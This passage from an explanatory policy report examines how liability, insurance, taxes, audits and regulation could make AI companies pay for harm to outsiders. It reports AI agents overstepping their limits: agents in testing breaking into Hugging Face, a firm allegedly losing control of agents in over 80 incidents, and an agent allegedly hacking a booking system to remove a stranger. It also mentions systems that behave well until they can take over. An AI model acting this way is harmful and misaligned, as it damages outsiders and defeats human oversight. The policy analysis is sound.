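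If the publisher instead replaces her with an AI service that costs $10,000, it saves $40,000. If she then finds other work at $35,000, the publisher could pay her the $15,000 she has lost and still be $25,000 better off, but nothing in the market makes it do so. Economists would call the change efficient, but she may reasonably think it unfair.

Pecuniary externalities can also cause losses that other people's gains don't offset. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets with missing insurance or poor information are generally inefficient, partly because of effects that work through prices. The translator might have bought insurance against her profession becoming obsolete, but almost nobody sells it. If she loses her work and then her home, the harm to her family may be much greater than the benefit of slightly cheaper books to thousands of readers.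 The ten funds that sold the same share also hurt one another by pushing down its price, and the damage would spread if the fall bankrupted some of them.

In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) attribute a stronger claim to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that companies put too much effort into saving labour because they ignore the social benefit of workers' wages. Bryan and Teodoridis reply to such concerns in general by asking regulators to specify which market failure they want to correct.

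Lost tax revenue could be one such effect. Suppose an employer pays a worker $50,000, plus $10,000 in tax on her wages. It will replace her with a $55,000 machine to save $5,000. If she finds no other job, the government loses the $10,000, a loss the employer had no reason to count. But if she soon finds similar work, the government loses almost nothing, so the size of this externality depends on how quickly people find new jobs.

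A worker who loses her job to AI can often name the employer that replaced her and the product that now does her work. But she has little to gain from the safety that customers pay for, because a more reliable AI system would probably have replaced her sooner.

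## Whether liability and insurance can charge companies for outsiders' losses

An AI company would protect outsiders out of self-interest if it had to pay for their losses. Courts can make it pay damages after an accident, and insurers can turn the risk of damages into an annual premium. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that neither would be necessary if the people at risk could easily bargain with the company.

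In the $400m example, three measures that protect only outsiders would cost $60m and prevent $262.5m of harm. If the law allows the company to impose the risk, outsiders gain by paying it $60m, or somewhat more, to take the measures. If outsiders have a legal right to be safe, the company needs their permission to impose the risk, and its cheapest option is to take the three measures and pay $37.5m for the remaining harm. The company takes the same measures in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for them.

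Coase stressed that bargaining is often too expensive. If the outsiders are 30 million people who each face $10 of expected harm, each would gain at most $6.75 from the deal. Finding each person, explaining the danger and getting a signature could easily cost more than that. If outsiders have to pay, each can also leave the paying to others, as with the factory smoke. If the company instead needs everyone's permission, each can hold out for a larger payment.

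A single victim can negotiate more easily, but usually only after the harm. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what its agents had done during the July break-in, and for $100m of computing power to help defend the wider community. OpenAI had not agreed when *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, described the request. The two companies had no contract at the time, so Hugging Face had little to bargain with beyond publicity and the threat of a lawsuit.

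### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between them a core dispute about AI agents.

Strict liability and negligence can lead to the same precautions. In the version of the $400m example where every measure is shared, four measures are best for society. They cost $80m and leave $6.25m of harm to customers and $18.75m to outsiders. A strictly liable company buys all four because it counts everyone's losses. A company under a negligence rule also buys all four if courts regard them as reasonable care, because with fewer it would owe outsiders for their losses. But once it has bought them, it owes outsiders nothing for the remaining $18.75m.

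This can keep a harmful product on sale. If the product is worth $90m to the company and its customers before safety costs and accidents, they gain a net $3.75m under negligence, so the company sells it. Outsiders lose $18.75m, so society is $15m worse off. Under strict liability, the company faces the full cost of $105m and does not sell the product.

But if the product also gives strangers $30m of benefits, such as medical discoveries that anyone can use, society is $15m better off. A strictly liable company would still withhold the product because it can't charge for those benefits. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits a risky activity brings others.

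Negligence law works badly when nobody knows how to make a system safe. A company that used every known method might win in court, even if it could have waited or spent more on research. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that courts should treat creating powerful systems we don't understand as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the foreseeable harm that makes it dangerous.

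European lawmakers have made little progress on either rule for AI. According to CSIS, the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, although a 2024 revision of its product liability law covers software and AI. British law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product, so a victim has to prove negligence in an industry with no settled standard of care.

### When the damage is bigger than the company

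Both rules have a weakness, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages beyond that amount doesn't deter it.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). In the example, an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters if prevention costs them real money now.

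If this disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected harm is $50bn. The company can lose only $800bn, so its own expected loss is $8bn, or 16% of the total. A $10bn precaution that removed the danger completely would be worthwhile for society, but buying it would leave the company $2bn worse off. A company worth $4 trillion would have an expected loss of $40bn and would buy the precaution, so the rising valuations of AI companies reduce the problem.

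Baker thinks that "little incentive" is too vague and tries to measure the shortfall. He assumes a one-in-10,000 chance of the disaster and treats $400bn as the most the company can lose, because much of its value is goodwill. The company therefore bears only $40m, or 8%, of the $500m expected harm. But the first dollars spent on safety achieve the most in his model, so the company still spends $13.3m, more than a third of the $35.2m that would be best for society. The $400bn limit may be too low, since bankruptcy would cost the owners the company's full $800bn value, however little the victims collected.

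Shavell showed that negligence can sometimes give a company that can't pay in full a better incentive than strict liability. If a precaution costs $5bn and halves the 1% chance of harm, a strictly liable company will refuse it, because its expected loss falls by only $4bn, from $8bn to $4bn. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution could free the company from liability altogether, saving it $8bn and making the precaution worth buying.

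Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a proposal to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Five companies worth $800 billion each could cover $4 trillion of the damage in Ball's example. The careless company could still lose no more than its own value, but the other four would have a reason to watch it, though they would need to see enough of its work to notice the danger. An article in Lawfare making the same case cites an estimate that covid cost the United States $16 trillion, four times what all five companies could pay.

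### Proving who caused the harm

Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person removed might blame the user, the business that deployed the agent, the cloud provider or the model's developer, and each could blame the others. Open-weight models make it even harder to divide responsibility.

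When victims can prove only some of their cases, a company considers only the part of the harm it expects to pay for. If outsiders in the $400m example win damages for one loss in four, the first outsider-only measure saves the company $37.5m and the second saves it $18.75m. If each measure costs $20m, the company buys only the first and leaves outsiders with $150m of harm, four times as much as if it had bought all three. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times the damages in the cases victims win, if the company could afford to pay them.

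Contracts can also shift losses away from the model provider. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a business pays $200,000 a year for a model and its agent does $5m of damage to a stranger, the business could recover at most 4% of that from OpenAI. The stranger never signed the contract, so it doesn't bind her, but she would have to prove a separate case against OpenAI.

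Deliberate misuse adds another difficulty because the criminal, who is the obvious person to hold liable, may be impossible to find or have no money. Holding the developer liable would give it a reason to add safeguards, but it might also have to pay for crimes it could not reasonably have prevented. A developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, and a foreign developer may ignore a court's judgment.

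In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that victims of some disasters could not in practice be compensated. His examples include human extinction and the collapse of the legal system, which would leave no working court. They also include smaller disasters, such as one that killed a million people, where the damages would exceed any company's assets and any plausible insurance. At $10m for each death, those damages would be $10 trillion.

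### Charging for near misses

Weil's answer is to charge companies while courts can still collect. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the liability that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. A court would impose them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. One simple way to set the amount is:

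*punitive damages = U/n*

*U* is the damage that victims could never collect, and *n* is the expected number of near misses per catastrophe. In Ball's example, *U* is $4.2 trillion. If *n* is 100, each near miss costs the company $42 billion in punitive damages. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company should expect one near miss on average, so it should expect to pay $42 billion in punitive damages. Adding the $8 billion it already expected to lose gives $50 billion, the whole expected harm.

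If there were only two near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $2.1 trillion, which the company could not pay. The method works only if near misses are more than about five times as common as catastrophes of this size. Weil concedes that liability deters large disasters only if smaller, more likely incidents accompany them. If an AI system behaved well until it could take over, there would be no earlier incidents for courts to punish, and he is unsure whether any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks.

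Nobody knows the true value of *n*. For the same accident, an expert who put it at 100 would recommend a punitive award of $42bn, while one who put it at 10,000 would recommend $420m. A rough estimate may still be better than charging nothing, but a court that set the $42bn award 20 times too high would bankrupt the company over one small accident.

American law also makes it harder to charge companies for outsiders' losses. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's ordinary damages would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10m of harm, nine times the damages would be $90m, about 0.2% of the $42bn that would follow from Weil's reasoning.

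Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, as Weil accepts. They could, for example, train a system to avoid small, visible failures while leaving the underlying fault in place. A penalty of billions would give them a strong reason to hide incidents. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, even though it faced no such penalty.

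Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regard liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem. A company that pays for the harm has a reason to find worthwhile precautions itself, without a regulator having to decide what they are. This advantage is smallest for disasters that come without warning, because the company never faces a claim small enough for it to pay.

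### How an insurer could turn damages into standards

Insurance can make a company pay for risk before an accident happens. If a company has a 1% yearly chance of owing $10bn, full cover will cost at least $100m a year. A $20m measure that halves the chance could reduce the premium by $50m, so the company would buy it. The insurer must be able to check that the measure works, or the company could collect the discount without becoming safer.

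According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers can require customers to meet safety standards, charge less for safer practices, audit or monitor customers, and refuse claims from those who break their policy's terms.

*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argues for combining insurance with standards and audits for advanced AI. Standards specify what a company should do, auditors check that it has done it, and the insurer loses money if either proves inadequate. The three founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents based on its own safety framework (Fortune, 2025), so they would profit if lawmakers and businesses accepted the argument.

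Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, compare this with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building practices. Trout consults for AIUC. CSIS gives later examples of insurers improving safety. Fire insurers founded a body in 1896 that still writes model safety codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

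Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on improving security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably helped finance the criminals. An insurer that charges enough can profit from a dangerous activity without making it safer.

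A company also has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. In Ball's example, full cover would cost at least $50bn, but the company's own expected loss is only $8bn. The rest would pay to protect outsiders, so a law would have to make the company buy full cover. CSIS reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

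Each American nuclear operator carries private insurance, the industry shares the cost of a second layer, and the government backs both. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlined a similar system for AI, with about $500m of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. A $30bn pool would cover 0.6% of the damage in Ball's example.

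If the government covered the rest for free, it would compensate victims without giving companies any further reason to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee based on the risk, as estimated in surveys of experts and the developers themselves. In Ball's example, the fee for the uncollectible part would be $42bn, and halving the chance of disaster would save the company $21bn. Managers would see that saving before any disaster or near miss. The fee would be only as accurate as the estimates, and developers would benefit from low ones, so Trout proposes a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

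AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* considers catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. They would demand more interest if they thought the disaster was likely, so a dangerous developer would pay more for cover if the bond covered it alone.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

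Many insurers instead prepared to stop covering AI losses. In *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, Recamara (2026) reports that standard forms excluding generative AI from general business liability insurance became available in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of the requests by April. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends Fathom's plan for licensed AI verifiers, so the paper may overstate the danger of these exclusions.

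Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the victim alleged that AI was used. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

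However, an insurer that wins approval for an exclusion doesn't have to use it, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. According to CSIS, insurance for physical injuries and property damage caused by AI faults was still available under ordinary business policies. Outsiders hurt by a delivery robot might therefore still be able to collect, while those hurt by a chatbot's false accusation might not. In July, the organisation that writes the standard forms confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

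Insurers have practical reasons for caution. EconoFact cites a lack of reliable data and a fear of extremely high costs. CSIS adds that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how well those customers control them. Normally, only a few of an insurer's customers have a fire in the same week, but 10,000 customers using the same faulty model could all make claims at once.

Even the largest AI companies can buy only limited cover. OpenAI reportedly had up to about $300m of cover in October 2025, while the claims against it ran to billions. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn copyright settlement and was reportedly paying part of it from its own funds. A rich company without insurance still has to pay damages, so it still has a reason to be careful and loses only the insurer's inspections and advice. But if an uninsured business with $100,000 uses an agent that could do $5m of damage to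 a stranger, it stands to lose only 2% of that amount, so it has less reason to be careful.

Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. AIUC offers cover of up to $50m, and in November Cowbell announced a separate policy for smaller American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and AIUC's $50m limit is one hundred-thousandth of the damage in Ball's example. These policies could substantially help people harmed by ordinary accidents long before insurers could cover a catastrophe.

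### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier state suits concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, but this one centres on a victim that had not been using the product. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also argues that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

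The suit relies partly on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or many people. The state can therefore act for people who never dealt with OpenAI and may not know they are at risk, so millions of outsiders don't have to organise. California also alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

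California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged violations and penalize the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, $2,500 each per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people OpenAI had misled, they would total $5bn. The larger sum would still not measure what outsiders lost in the break-in, or what they might have lost in a worse one, because it would depend on how many people OpenAI had misled.

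OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, published technical and independent reports, and wants to work with the state on industry-wide standards. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find the whole industry careless. Under strict liability, it would be no defence for OpenAI to show that other labs face the same challenge.

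In early December, the case was less than three weeks old and the allegations were unproven. A victory for California could establish that a state may force an AI company to protect outsiders even during internal tests. But the suit doesn't seek damages for Hugging Face, which might still have to sue separately to recover its losses. A court order requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests better, for example, could protect future outsiders more directly than a payment, but the judge would have to decide which precautions were good enough.

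## Audits, taxes and common rules as a source of demand for safety

A court can make an AI company pay only after an accident, and it can't collect more than the company has. Governments can act before anything goes wrong by taxing risk, requiring tests or setting limits that bind every company. These measures create demand for auditors and safety researchers, much as building codes create demand for fire alarms. But AI companies would then be buying safety because of a government tax or rule, not because their customers had asked for it.

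### A tax equal to the harm

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to outsiders. In the version of the $400m example where some measures protect only outsiders, a company that bought none of those measures would owe $300m in tax. The first measure costs $20m and lowers the tax by $150m. As in Coase's bargain, the company buys three measures, and it pays $37.5m in tax on the remaining harm. No official has to choose the measures, because the company responds to a price as it would in a market, but the government has to work out what that price should be.

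If the government estimated the harm at a quarter of its true size, the company would buy only one measure and outsiders would suffer $150m of harm. Society would be a net $72.5m worse off than under the correct tax. If the estimate were four times too high, the company would buy five measures, and the last two would cost $11.9m more than the harm they prevented. Overestimating costs society less here, unless it drives a good product off the market. The overestimate would raise the company's bill for measures and tax from $97.5m to $137.5m, so it would withdraw a product worth $120m to itself and its customers, although society would be better off with it.

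Estimates for catastrophes can differ by far more than a factor of four. For Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion disaster, the tax would be $50bn if the chance were 1% and $500m if it were one in 10,000. There is no record of past disasters from which to judge which estimate is closer.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Pigouvian taxes (taxes on harm) are limited in implementation and scope, and that other taxes can address harm indirectly by raising public money. For example, a tax on computing power could fund safety research. It would be easier to calculate than a tax on harm, but a company could not reduce its bill by making its AI safer.

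### When the developer is an optimist

Taxes can also fail because companies and governments disagree about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer with a finished system that might harm outsiders. The developer is more optimistic about this risk than the regulator. It can release the system to everyone, or test it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to continue.

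A tax on the harm that actually occurs works like full liability. It gives the developer the right incentive if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but a developer that is more optimistic expects a smaller tax bill. Suppose a system is worth $6bn and the regulator expects it to do $10bn of harm. A developer that expects only $2bn of harm will release it, even if it intends to pay the tax.

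The regulator could instead tax developers in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But to get the size of the test right, it would have to adjust the tax to what each developer believed. More optimistic developers would owe more, so every developer would have a reason to sound pessimistic.

The model's solution is a two-stage rule. If there is little uncertainty about the harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it allows a test with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The limit matters because a test can also harm outsiders, and the developer would choose too large a test. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. A tax that took all the revenue from an unapproved release could achieve the same result, but it would effectively be a ban.

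*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, assumed that the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. It let the developer choose how novel, and therefore how risky, to make its system. The table shows how each policy performed.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| The regulator must approve the release | Developers still design systems that are too risky |
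| The developer must test for harm to outsiders | Not enough alone |
| The developer is liable for all harm | Best possible outcome |
| The developer is liable only up to a limit | Too much risk |
| Mandatory testing and limited liability together | Close to the best outcome, if testing is cheap |

A hypothetical case shows why testing and liability work better together. A system would earn its developer $10bn, but there is a 10% chance that it would do $200bn of harm, and the developer could pay at most $50bn. Without a test, the developer expects to pay $5bn in damages, so it releases the system even though the expected harm is $20bn. Suppose a small test reveals whether the system is harmful. After a bad result, the developer knows it would owe $50bn and earn only $10bn, so it withdraws the system voluntarily. But an optimistic developer might dismiss the bad result as a false alarm, in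 which case the regulator would need the power to refuse approval.

Limited trials are already common in finance. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have done the same. Guerreiro and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a limited release of this kind, which shows that a company will sometimes choose one even when no rule requires it.

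A small trial can show whether people use an image generator to humiliate their acquaintances, but it would reveal much less about a crisis that happens only when 100 banks share a model, or about a system that behaves well until it can take over. The 2026 model also defines the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so it doesn't provide evidence that regulators judge risk better than developers do. If the optimists are right, the rule delays useful products without any benefit.

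### Buying oversight from private regulators

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would set the outcome that AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to check that they do. The law would create demand for oversight by requiring every company to buy it from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for this business, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper tests.

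The government also has to decide how to reward the private regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two methods in a model where 50 regulators and 50 AI companies gradually copy whichever of their peers do best. A thorough regulator spends one unit more than a careless one. In the main example, it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless regulator never does. Skipping safety lets a company develop AI 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster. A company that gets caught has to slow down. Companies can see how thorough their regulator is before deciding whether to skip safety.

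The first method, a bounty, pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. The second, which the paper calls a vigilant incentive, pays the regulator unless it misses unsafe conduct. The table shows each regulator's profit for a payment of 1.2 units, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
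|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because it describes companies that oversight can influence. Under a bounty, a thorough regulator deters these companies from skipping safety and then has nobody left to catch. It loses money and stops investing in good tests, and the companies go back to skipping safety. A bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of thoroughness even when every company is unsafe. A larger one would attract some regulators at first, but they would still lose their income once the companies became safe.

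The vigilant method pays regulators for deterring unsafe conduct, even when there is none to catch. A thorough regulator earns 0.2 in the bottom row, while a careless one loses its payment. But when companies are safe anyway, a careless regulator earns more than a thorough one, so some regulators become complacent and unsafe conduct can return.

The government must also be able to discover what a regulator missed. If it finds only half of the misses, a careless regulator keeps its payment half the time, so the payment must exceed 2 units to make thoroughness worthwhile. If it finds one miss in ten, the payment must exceed 10 units. The government therefore still needs its own experts, as Bova and colleagues stress.

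They also find that a government regulator with the same 60% success rate would deter more unsafe conduct than the private ones, but it would slow companies down even when the danger was too small to justify the delay. Private regulators cause less of this unnecessary delay because they give up on thorough testing where it doesn't change how companies behave. If harm to outsiders is large, unnecessary delay matters less and the case for strict oversight is stronger.

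### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Bova and colleagues expect companies that choose and pay their own regulators to pay more to those they think will judge them favourably. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company $100m, and a strict auditor has a 60% chance of ordering a month of repairs while a lenient one has a 10% chance. The company would pay up to $50m extra for the lenient auditor. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because bond issuers paid for the ratings.

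Customers may instead favor strict auditors. A hospital would prefer an AI system that had passed a strict audit for errors in patients' records, provided it knew which auditors were strict. The hospital has less reason to care how strictly the auditor checked whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. Auditors' reputations are therefore likely to protect customers better than they protect outsiders.

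The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. A similar arrangement for AI would remove some of the competition that regulatory markets are supposed to encourage, because companies could no longer choose a regulator with better methods.

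### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
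- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties, so a company that broke its promises would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Companies may still respond to the threat of stricter rules. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

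The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. If they keep the results private, customers can't use them to choose a safer model, and outsiders can't learn of a danger from them. Even good audits would then add little to market demand for safety.

The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan applied his race model to it and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but companies would respond by going faster, which would cancel part of the benefit. In the model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to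 66%.

That calculation leaves out how well an auditor might spot a dangerous system before it does harm, which could be the main benefit. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

### The power to block a release

The American government introduced a voluntary test in June. Newsday reported that an executive order gave the government up to a month to check the most advanced AI systems for threats to national security before developers released them. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead.

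That month, Amodei welcomed the order in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but proposed going further. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were unacceptable. A public agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft, or the government could authorise private testers in a regulatory market. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

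Under this plan, a company could not win customers by releasing a system that had failed its tests, so releasing first would be worth less. Common rules also make safety cheaper in a race. In the example with a $4bn prize, a rule that made every competitor take the same measures would lower the cost of each measure from $60m back to $20m, and customer demand alone would then lead the company to buy two. A foreign competitor not bound by the rule could undo this saving.

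Blocking releases would not address every risk. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research system that OpenAI had never released, so a test just before release would have come too late. The four dangers also do not include sexual images of real people or the risk that many banks will make the same mistake.

Strict rules can favour large companies. Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) argues that dominant firms have the most resources to adapt to rigid regulation, and that such regulation may also stifle useful applications. If a set of tests cost $20m, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10bn in sales, but half at one with $40m. Amodei's threshold would exempt most small developers, because few can afford enough computing power to reach it. It would also exempt a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

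Large companies may gain even more if they help to write the rules. In August the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a new voluntary testing framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy. A company can't easily prepare for a test that only its larger rivals have seen. Fewer competitors might reduce the danger of a race, as in Gan's model, but would leave customers with less choice and give a few companies more power.

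Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He says Anthropic supported only disclosure rules at first because laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He also complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get regulatory approval, and wants the process to be faster for medicines developed with AI. Tests for AI models could become just as slow if regulators kept adding requirements without removing any. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

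### Who pays for extra safety research

A rule that requires more safety research must take resources from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. As in Gan's race model, the company takes 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator can move computing power to safety research from either of the other two uses.

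If customers give up the computing power, AI advances at the same speed but customers get less service. In the baseline, the regulator lets them lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the split of computing power stays the same throughout, this raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the customers' share to 35.2%. Customers lose more than a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5% of the value, because the model assumes each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before.

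Doing more of the safety research early is better because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in all the later ones. Customers also lose less, because the early models are less useful. This timing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance is lower.

Customers get worse service in exchange for this improvement, but they don't choose the trade. In a free market, each would be tempted to switch to a company that kept its full service, as with safeguards against biological weapons. The demand for safety research therefore comes from the regulator.

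Taking the computing power from capability research removes more danger per unit, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays better models and the end of capability research, when its computing power becomes free for other uses. If customers could use all of that power at once, they would lose a lot from the delay, and funding the safety work directly would be cheaper for them. If they could use none of it, capability research would be the cheaper source. Which source is cheaper also depends on how much a company already spends on research. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Using those figures, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use all the computing power it freed.

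Enforcement would be difficult because safety research can also make models more capable, so a company could relabel some of its ordinary work as safety research. Voluntary promises are also hard to rely on. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to support research on controlling superintelligent AI with 20% of the computing power it had secured, but disbanded the team responsible the following year.

The fall from 75% to 51% rests on the same AI Futures Project scenario as Gan's race model, so it is not an estimate of the real danger. The model sets the benefit of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, a judgment taken from that scenario. The result also depends on the regulator stopping the company from spending more than half of its computing power on capability research. Without that limit, racing companies would offset part of the extra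 safety work by speeding up, as they do in the race model.
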